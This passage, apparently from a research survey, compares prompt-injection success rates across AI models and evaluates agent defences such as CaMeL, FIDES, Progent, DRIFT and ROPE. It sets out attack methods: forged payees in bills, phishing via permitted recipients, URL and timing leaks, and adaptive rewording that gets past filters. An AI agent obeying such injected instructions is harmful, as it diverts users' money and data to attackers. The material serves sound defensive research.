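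Other companies also combine defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's as hardened system prompts, spotlighting, a detection service called Prompt Shields, and the system-level defence FIDES. If one of these layers fails, another may catch the attack. Attack success rates for the full product and the bare model are therefore not interchangeable, and a developer who builds on the bare model can't rely on the product's rate.

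### Newer Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

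Cheaper models matter too, because companies use them for high-volume work such as sorting incoming messages. In the 2025 contest series, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time, more than twice the rate for the larger Opus 4.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks.

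### Two tests of Reflection's Beam

Reflection AI does report task completion for Beam, an open-weight model. It adapted AgentDojo to its own agent software and ran 949 attacked cases per model. Every case used the same message, written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to do the attacker's task first. The company then repeated the test with a short warning in the developer's prompt that told the agent to treat tool results as data and carry on with the user's task. The task-completion figures below are for agents without the warning.

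| Model | Attack success, no warning | Attack success, with warning | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% | 51.2% |

Nemotron 3 Ultra has a lower attack success rate than Beam, but the utility columns show that it also finishes far fewer tasks, and Reflection AI attributes part of its low rate to the model not acting at all. Beam loses less than one percentage point of utility under attack. With the warning, it completed 88.6% of attacked tasks. Reflection AI graded task completion and attack success separately, so these figures may include some runs in which the attack also succeeded.

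Warning the agent that tool results are never a source of new instructions cut the attack's success rate against Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%, but the attack was a single fixed message that impersonated the user. Reflection AI claims this result only for that attack, and earlier prompting defences failed once attackers adapted.

In a harder test from the same report, Gray Swan took 85 records of agents doing coding and personal tasks, replayed each from the point where the agent read untrusted content, and let Shade make up to 200 attempts per case. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection AI says a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do better.

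The two tests of Beam gave different results because the attacker tried harder in the second. Beam with the warning looked nearly immune in the first test, but the results of the second suggest that a patient attacker would get in more than half the time.

### One model, several success rates

Published rates for a single model can differ even when the same company supplies the attacks. In the public contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 winning attacks from that contest on every model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

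These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The contest counted every attempt, including poor ones by beginners, while the replay used only attacks that had already succeeded against some model. The 63% figure counts cases in which any of 100 tries worked. Since 0.5% and 63% both describe Opus 4.5, a vendor or a critic could quote whichever figure suits them.

Attack success rates can rank two models, or two defences, only if both were tested under the same conditions. In the *SecPO* experiments, a search with up to 800 attempts broke GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of AgentDojo cases. Fewer attempts produced a higher rate on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, where 15 attempts broke the same model 20.8% of the time. The Gray Swan attacks had already worked on other models, whereas the search in *SecPO* had to find its own. The tasks and the agents' instructions also differed.

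### Have rates fallen enough to matter?

The best evidence of progress comes from running successive models through the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. The computer-use comparison may extend back to Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against that model, which would match 11 of 14 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 1 of 14 against Opus 5. If Anthropic kept the scenarios and the strength of the attacker the same, that is a large fall in under a year.

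On the benchmark from the 2025 contest, ten queries broke nearly every behaviour on most models that year. Anthropic has since stopped reporting results on it because its models had scored at or near perfect for several releases.

One objection is that the attacks are old. The 1,130 replayed injections come from a contest held before Opus 5 existed, and the coding attacker had practised on earlier models. If those included Opus 4.8, it looks weaker partly because the attacker knew it better. Success rates also depend heavily on which model an attack first beat. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks which had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A new model can therefore get a low rate on a replay test just because it is better than the models the attacks originally beat.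 Contest organisers also give developers the successful attacks on their own models, so a developer may have trained on attacks very similar to those in the test.

Anthropic developed these models, and it also helped to build the replay benchmark, ran the tests in its card and wrote the browser test. There is no sign that it hid bad results, and it published the 31.5% for Opus 4.8. But outsiders can't repeat the browser test or check how hard the testers tried. Earlier cards included a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

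Anthropic points out that its tests also favour the attacker in some ways, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. As with earlier adaptive tests, this point is weaker if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the setup.

The fall in success rates therefore helps most against an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of strangers' agents. An injection copied from last year's collections will probably fail against Opus 5, even without safeguards. Against a patient attacker with one target, it matters more that Opus 5 failed at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, and still did in 4 with probes on. A stronger test would let people attack the current model with its safeguards running and record whether the agent finished the user's task. Gray Swan has started a three-week public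 bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, has entered Beam.

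## Can software around the model guarantee safety whatever the model does?

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions. A system-level defence therefore assumes that an attacker will fool the model, and puts ordinary software between the model and its tools. This software allows or denies each tool call the model proposes according to a set of fixed rules, called a policy. Persuasive wording has no effect on fixed rules, so the protection can hold however badly the model behaves. But somebody has to write the rules, and for a task like paying a bill, it is hard to block fraudulent payments without blocking legitimate ones.

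In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six agent designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger consequential actions, such as sending data out or deleting files. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while running on current language models. Each of their designs gives up some flexibility to limit what an attacker can make the agent do.

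### Deciding before reading

In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. A customer-service agent might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password settings. The software carries out the choice and never shows the model the result. An injection in the result therefore can't influence the model, but the agent also can't use anything it finds.

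A plan-then-execute agent can guarantee that untrusted text won't add tool calls, because it fixes its list of calls before reading any of that text and then follows the list. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but can still rewrite the body of the email.

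How much this helps depends on the tools in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that tidies files using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both look harmless, but an injection could make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planning model has tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can then request an email to "the address in variable 1" without seeing the address, so nothing written in that variable can give it instructions.

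### CaMeL and the bill

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern by having the planning model write a complete program. For "pay the bill in this file", the program might look like this:

```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
payment = extract(bill, fields=["account", "amount"])
send_money(to=payment.account, amount=payment.amount)
```

It runs as follows:

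1. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the program before anything opens the file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the text of the bill.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the bill to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Here the records show that the account number and amount came from the bill.
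5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks these records against a policy that people wrote in advance for this set of tools.

In attack A, the bill contains an added instruction to send the user's private data to an outside address. The planning model never reads this instruction. The quarantined model reads it and may obey it, but that model has only the bill, with no tools or private data. The program contains no call that sends an email, and nothing in the bill can add one.

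Attack B, in which the thief has changed the account number, needs no extra call. The program asks for the account number in the bill, and the quarantined model correctly returns the thief's. An attacker can also leave the account number unaltered and add an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different one. Either way, the interpreter can trace the number to the bill but cannot verify that it is right. A policy that accepts payees from bills will allow the payment to the thief, while one that rejects them will also block the honest payment. As before, distinguishing the two payments requires evidence from outside the bill.

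CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers where actions and values come from, but not whether the values are correct. Untrusted text can't add steps to the program, although it can affect which branch runs if the planning model wrote a branch that depends on the data. A value can reach a tool only if the policy accepts its record.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) independently tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, and their results fit this description. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against one small model. Without a defence, 2,322 attacks succeeded against the same models. The attacks were static, but rewording matters less than usual here because the planning model never reads the injection.

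### Labels on the data

Some tasks don't suit a program written in advance. AgentDyn's tasks require agents to revise their plans as they read, and *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them.

Microsoft's FIDES system (Costa and colleagues) lets the model choose each step as it goes. It gives every piece of data two labels, one showing whether the data is trusted and one listing who may read it. Data combined from several sources carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

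Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments depend on trusted data alone. The second allows information into a channel, such as a group chat, only if everyone in the channel has permission to read it.

In an ordinary agent, the first policy would block almost everything after the first untrusted email, because that email stays in the model's context when it chooses later calls. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a variable and restrict the answer to a fixed form. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email. The planning model needs only a yes or no to decide whether to create one. A stranger can influence that answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so the operator may choose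 a policy that lets the agent act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, which leaves out cases that AgentDojo misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text in variables stopped most of the attacks, but the agent could still choose to read a variable, and then only the policies protected it.

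The labelling made the test easier for the defence, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The labels therefore couldn't miss an attack. A real operator has to work out which fields outsiders can write to, and an injection in a field wrongly marked as trusted would get past both policies.

FIDES also leaves the bill unpaid under the first policy, because the account number comes from an untrusted file. Costa and colleagues report that many banking tasks fail this way by design.

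### Rules that a model writes

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model write rules for each task. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting the posting rule to that name.

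A solver, a program that reasons exactly about logical conditions, compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. The software immediately applies changes that only remove permissions, but someone has to approve any change that adds one before it takes effect. If an injection in one of the emails tells the agent to forward the inbox, the model that writes the rules might also follow it and propose allowing forwarding. That would add a permission, so the approver could refuse it.

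Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But an operator can set Progent to approve every change automatically, which removes this protection.

Progent's guarantee doesn't stop attack B. The request names no payee, so the first rules may allow a payment to any account. After the agent reads the forged bill, the model may restrict the rule to the account number on the bill. This change only removes permissions, so the software applies it without asking anyone, and the rules then allow payments only to the thief.

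*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the decision to models. One model reads the user's request and writes the expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist of arguments for each. As the agent works, software compares its calls with this plan. An unplanned call that only reads data goes ahead. If an unplanned call would change something or contact an outsider, a second model judges whether it fits what the user wanted. If that model rejects the call, DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. A third model checks tool results for instructions that conflict with the request, and software masks those instructions.

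This lets the agent adapt, but an attacker can try to fool the judging model too. Ma and colleagues tested DRIFT with AutoDojo, which keeps rewriting an injection in response to the defence. On Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate rose from 7.1% with a static attack to 28.5% with AutoDojo.

### Checking where each argument came from

ROPE keeps the model that sets the rules away from untrusted text. Before deployment, its operator lists the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each a default rule. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request, this list and some facts about the user's account. It then decides which of three kinds of source may supply each argument:

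- the user's request
- a sender or other source that the user named, if the platform can authenticate it
- the user's own records, such as past orders

The router can also fix an argument to a particular value or leave it unrestricted. The agent then works normally and can read anything. Before any call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary software checks that each restricted argument appears in full in text from a permitted source.

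Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which Lily has emailed the user a link to a document, and the user wants to send her a summary. DRIFT's planner guessed Lily's address from the request alone, so DRIFT later refused her real one. ROPE accepted the address because it came from an email that the platform had authenticated as hers. It would not have accepted the address from a message that only claimed to be from Lily.

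They prove that an argument with a restricted source can never take a value that appears only in text an attacker could have written. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change whether the software accepts a given value, because the software doesn't read the injection. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts, but AutoDojo gained almost nothing against ROPE. The same group built both AutoDojo and ROPE, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

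The proofs assume that the platform reports senders accurately and that the operator's list leaves out no dangerous tool or argument. They also assume that the user's records contain only trusted values, but the agent could break this assumption. For example, an injection might get it to save the thief's account as a contact and pay that contact later. ROPE prevents this if every tool that writes to such a record checks the new value at least as strictly as any tool that will later use it.

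In a test much like the bill task, the user asked an agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. There was no attack, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. It would have refused a forged account number for the same reason. If the user had paid this company before, a rule accepting accounts from past transactions could have allowed this payment and still blocked one to a thief's account.

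The systems therefore differ in what a model contributes to the security decision and what that model has read.

| System | What the software checks | What a model contributes | Does that model read untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The source and readers of each value | The program | No |
| FIDES | Trust and reader labels | Nothing beyond proposing calls | Not applicable |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | The rules and their updates | Yes, for updates |
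| DRIFT | Expected calls and arguments | The plan, and judgments about departures from it | Yes, during the run |
| ROPE | The source of each sensitive argument | The choice of rule for each argument | No |

### Who writes the policy?

Software that enforces a policy perfectly will still let an attack through if the policy allows it. Using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, Ma and colleagues measured how much the choice of policy matters by replacing ROPE's router with fixed rules and changing nothing else.

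| Which values the policy accepts | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only values in the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Values allowed by the default rules | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Values allowed by the router's rules | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value the agent has found | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The router made the agent more useful than the default rules did and reduced security very little. But this router ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent's own. Over 60 tasks, it made only two rules looser than the default. When Gemini 3 Flash was the router, it loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. An operator can forbid the router to loosen any default. This restriction brought the attack success rate down to zero for every model tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15–18% of tasks.

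A company running a small model on its own machines may want that model to write the policy too. Xu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models. In each run, the same model acted as the agent and wrote whatever the defence needed. Thirteen of the models had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest had 35 billion. IPIGuard, which is in the table, has the model draw up a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any results.

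| Defence | What the model writes | Models with at least one successful attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 | 2,322 |
| Progent | Privilege rules | 14 | 676 |
| IPIGuard | Graph of tool calls | 13 | 435 |
| DRIFT | Expected calls and a checklist | 11 | 214 |
| CaMeL | Program | 3 | 20 |

Even DRIFT's four clean results are misleading. On those models, the agent finished fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack, so the attacks failed mainly because the agent did so little.

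If a model makes a mistake when writing Progent's rules, it can permit an attack, whereas a mistake in CaMeL's program usually means that the program doesn't run. With eight of the 15 models, CaMeL had no working program in more than 15% of runs, even after up to ten repair attempts. The worst was Granite 4.2 8B, which returned no code at all in 68% of runs.

Larger models didn't solve the problem within the range tested. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models followed injections more often, and the rules they wrote didn't offset this. These results may not hold for the strongest models, which are far larger than any in the test. All four defences were designed mainly for large hosted models, and the router results suggest that a strong model can choose rules well if it is given only trusted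 text.

### Taking the policy from the tools

Xu and colleagues propose that no model should write the policy. Their defence, CapLite, derives it from the tools' names and descriptions. It classifies a tool as reading if the description starts with a verb such as "get" or "search", and as writing if it starts with a verb such as "send", "delete" or "pay". CapLite blocks any tool it can't classify. It treats every argument of a writing tool as sensitive unless the argument is free text, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed list.

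In CapLite, the model sees only the user's request when it commits to its write calls, and it leaves blanks for details it has to look up. It then reads what it needs and fills the blanks by choosing from values that software has extracted. Before each call, software checks that every sensitive argument exactly matches something in the user's request. If no value matches, CapLite asks the user to confirm one.

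None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, because the design prevents an injection from adding a writing call or supplying a recipient the user didn't name. Both restrictions were necessary. When the researchers let the model add writing calls after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded on eight of the models, because an injection could request an extra action using values the user had mentioned for another purpose.

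The simple rules also miss some attacks. CapLite doesn't treat dates as sensitive, so an injection can change when a payment goes out. Small models often planned badly, so the defended agent completed 29% of attacked tasks on average, compared with 50% for undefended agents.

In the bill task, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the account number. The user would then have to catch attack B, and may be no better able than the software to recognise a forged number.

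Hand-written policies can have gaps because people forget things. If ROPE's operator leaves a dangerous argument off the list, the guarantee fails for that argument. A policy can also be too crude for the task. Ma and colleagues point out that a rule which only describes the form of a valid value can't separate the right value from an injected one of the same form. For example, a rule that accepts any correctly formatted account number will also accept an attacker's account number.

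### Corrupted answers

A policy that governs tool calls doesn't control everything an agent writes. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across their experiments. In 23 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its reply to the user, which requires no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked for a summary of an article to be sent to Alice, and the article told the agent to send her a phishing link. The user had named Alice, so the recipient passed the check, and nothing restricted the text of the message. In the remaining seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive detail from text that an attacker could write, as in attack B.

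Separating the models doesn't solve this either. If a planning model uses a quarantined model to summarise three emails, one of the emails can contain an instruction to return an empty summary. Dongol points out that a corrupted answer can also depend on everything the quarantined model receives, including secrets. If that model drafts a reply to a stranger with the user's private notes in its context, an injection in the stranger's email can put the notes into the draft. The planning model then sends the draft without reading it.

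One remedy is to give each piece of untrusted text to a separate copy of the model and accept only short, fixed answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices by asking a yes-or-no question about each file separately. A malicious file can pass as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer for any other file. This works for sorting and selecting, but not for summarising, because a summary has to be free text.

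For free text, DRIFT relies on the model that looks for suspicious instructions, which has the same weakness against an adaptive attacker as other filters. Alternatively, the planning model can write the reply without seeing the untrusted text. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a hotel review told the agent to repeat a sentence in its answer. Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite all failed to block this attack. CaMeL blocked it because its planning model never read the review.

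Hiding text can also cause new mistakes. In one case with no attacker, PFI, another system that keeps untrusted data from the planning model, masked the addresses in a user's inbox. The user had asked the agent to send some SSH keys to Alice Miller and said her address was in the inbox. According to Ma and colleagues, the planning model couldn't see the address, so it made one up and sent the keys there.

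### Leaks through permitted calls

A request for a web page can carry private text out in the address, as in Dongol's summariser example. Xu and colleagues tested 168 such attacks. Without a defence, 85 succeeded, compared with 69 against IPIGuard and 21 against Progent. Both of these defences let read-only tools run freely. No attack succeeded against CaMeL or CapLite. CapLite treats a web address as sensitive even in a tool that only reads, so the agent can open only addresses the user gave.

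Other leaks are harder to close. Besides leaks through the agent's choice of calls, FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through the timing of calls or the size of network messages. Fixing the sequence of calls in advance stops the choice of calls from revealing anything, but their timing may still reveal something, since a call can take longer for some data than for others. Such leaks matter most if an attacker can repeat them, as with the automatic retries around CaMeL.

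### Users who approve without reading

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, most of these systems either refuse or ask the user. The user knows what they wanted, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the person who approves.

How hard it is for users to check an agent's actions depends on what they are shown. Most people can check the recipient of an email on a computer screen, but checking a long message through a voice assistant is much harder. Few users can judge a list of system commands. Even a careful reader can miss private data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

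Actions that look safe, such as emails to colleagues, can still do harm. An attacker could use the agent to ask a colleague to approve a security change or ignore an alert, and the colleague would have reason to trust the email because it came from the user's account. Exempting such actions would reduce the number of questions and still stop data from leaving the company, but it would allow this attack.

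Developers can make approvals fewer and more specific. Progent requests approval only when permissions would grow. Dongol's approval examples showed that an injection can exploit far less when the user approves the exact message rather than the next use of the sending tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from could also make human checks more effective. In the bill task, a request that shows only the amount and the account number gives the user little basis for a decision. If it also showed that the account number appears only in this file and that the user has never paid it before, the user would have a reason to look for an old invoice or call the company.

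None of these tests measured how well real people make these decisions. The DRIFT evaluation treated every question to the user as a refused tool call, and the CapLite evaluation counted the whole task as failed if the system asked the user anything. In one CapLite case, a simulated user who always knew the right answer completed the task with a single confirmation. A real user who approves out of habit would also complete tasks, but would let attack B through.

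### Browsers and products

These designs work best when the platform can identify who wrote each piece of text. An email service can authenticate a sender, and a bank can identify the account behind a payment. But a web page usually arrives as one block of text, which may mix the site's own text with strangers' comments and advertisements. Unless the platform can trace the whole page to an authenticated source, ROPE treats all of it as untrusted, even if the user named the site.

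The policies above restrict arguments with a clear meaning, such as a recipient or an amount, so they are harder to apply to agents that operate a screen. A mouse click has only a position, so the software would first have to work out what the button does, and the button's label may itself be untrusted text.

Agents that call ordinary tools are easier to protect. Progent's developers have connected it to two common toolkits, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, without changing the agents themselves, and Microsoft lists FIDES among its own defences. A system like ROPE also requires the platform to pass on each value's origin with the value. Ma and colleagues say many platforms already hold this information but coverage is uneven, and the software that runs the agent has to preserve it until the tool call.

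## How much of the user's task survives the defence?

A policy that blocks a payment to a thief may also block the payment the user wants, and a filter that deletes an injection may also delete the bill containing it. Measuring this trade-off requires running the same agents with and without each defence, against an attacker who adapts. Ma and colleagues did this with AutoDojo, testing ten defences on five models.

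### The AutoDojo test

AutoDojo's attacker is much weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues used. It can write to a source that the agent will read, but it doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, and it never sees the agent's reasoning. It learns only how many times each injection succeeded, because a thief diverting payments would see only the payments that arrive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, compares the best injections so far, proposes reasons they worked and writes a new one. The attacker gets six rounds per target, and each injection has to work across all the user requests that lead the agent to the same source.

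The main tests use 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The Reminder defence adds a sentence to every tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in that result. DataFilter is a language model trained to return each tool result with any injections removed. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector delete the sentences they flag and pass on the rest.

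The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that readily obeys injections, so the effect of each defence is easy to see.

| Defence | Clean utility | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Utility under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 41.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 42.4% |
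| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 45.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 42.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 49.6% |

PIGuard looked perfect in the static test, but six rounds of rewriting the injections raised the attack success rate to 28.0%. Twelve rounds raised it only to 30.8%. Telling the attacker why its injections failed, including PIGuard's scores, lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the attacker began to write text that got past the filter but no longer worked on the agent.

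In some rows the adaptive attack does worse than the static one. The adaptive attack can't reuse an existing injection in this test, but a real attacker could use whichever attack works better, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer estimate.

CaMeL is the most effective defence overall, with an attack success rate of at most 1.8% on any of the five models. It also reduces clean utility the most on four of them. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent finishes only 15 of the 57 tasks, down from 38. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cuts clean utility from 70.2% to 45.6%. The undefended model already resisted nearly every attack, so DRIFT only reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks from seven to six, out of 389.

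Progent and ROPE reduce clean utility less. Ma and colleagues report a drop of no more than 7 points, but only for the three models in their main results. On GPT-5.4-mini, ROPE lowers clean utility by 10.5 points. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent lowers it by 10.6 points and ROPE by about 16, based on the results for the separate suites. One task is worth almost 2 points, and the researchers ran each test once, so gaps of a few points mean little.

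### Counting safe completions

Utility under attack in this table includes runs in which the attack also succeeded. Ma and colleagues don't report how many such runs there were, but with ROPE the agent finished 49.6% of tasks and the attack succeeded in 4.4% of cases. So in at least 45.2% of runs, the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed.

The same subtraction gives at least 38.1% for Progent and at least 36.0% for DRIFT. For CaMeL the figure is exactly 24.9%, because no attack succeeded. Without a defence it could be from zero to 41.4%. A user of this agent is therefore better off under attack with ROPE than with no defence. CaMeL may also be better than no defence, depending on how often the undefended agent finished the user's task but also did what the attacker wanted.

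About 40–50% of attacks succeed against the undefended agent, the two prompting defences and PromptGuard. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE have far lower attack success rates and complete at least as many of the user's tasks under attack. A trade-off appears with CaMeL, which stops the 4.4% of attacks that still succeed against ROPE but completes half as many tasks under attack.

On all five models, Progent beats both PIGuard and Protect AI's detector on adaptive attack success, clean utility and utility under adaptive attack. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, even Reminder, a one-sentence prompt, beats them on all three. Its clean utility is 89.5% and 5.9% of adaptive attacks succeed, compared with 45.6% and 10.5% for PIGuard. Prompting defences collapsed under longer searches, so Reminder is no substitute for a real defence, but the comparison shows how poorly these filters trade utility for security.

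### When the user leaves the decision to the document

How well a defence works also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three classes. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details. In a parameter-open task, the user gives the action but leaves some details, such as the amount, to be found in a document. In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to be found in the document. The last two classes are under-specified. The table shows how often the adaptive attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini.

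| Class | Example | No defence | PIGuard | Protect AI | DataFilter | Progent | DRIFT | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one given here | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 20.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Parameter-open | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Action-open | Do all the tasks on my to-do list | 79.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

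When the user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, a filter has almost nothing to distinguish an attacker's item from the genuine ones. Every genuine item is an instruction in a tool result, and the attacker's item can look the same. If the filter removes all instructions, the agent loses the list it was asked to complete, but leaving the list intact lets the attack through.

The bill task has a milder version of this problem. In one run, PIGuard detected the static injection in the bill and deleted it. The adaptive attacker then wrote its payment details as part of the invoice, without giving the agent any instruction. PIGuard let the whole file through, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill. This resembles attack B, the altered account number, except that here the attacker added text to the bill.

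The action-open figures come from only four tasks and 24 attack cases, and one of the four tasks just asks the agent to read a web page. Ma and colleagues concede that others might classify some tasks differently. When they repeated the test on AgentDyn, which has 12 action-open tasks, they found the same ordering in two of its three suites. In the third, which covers everyday errands, attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time in every class.

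Progent, DRIFT and ROPE resist attacks much better on action-open tasks, but partly because they don't let the agent do much. When the user asks the agent to carry out the items on a list, Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read. This blocks the attacker's item, but also any genuine item that sends a message or makes a payment. A policy that lets the list trigger such actions lets anyone who can write on the list trigger them too, unless the platform can trace the list to the user or to someone the user trusts. Progent's results also vary with the model. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded in five of the 24 action-open cases.

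### Instructions the agent needs

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes defences look better than they are, because an agent can plan 91 of the benchmark's 97 tasks before it reads anything. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring every instruction in them.

AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. In every task, the agent must change its plan partway through and follow at least one legitimate instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may refuse a payment above $500 until the agent enters a one-time code from the user's email. An agent that treats the bank's message as an attack can't make the payment.

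Li and colleagues tested ten defences with AgentDojo's standard static attack. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
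| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

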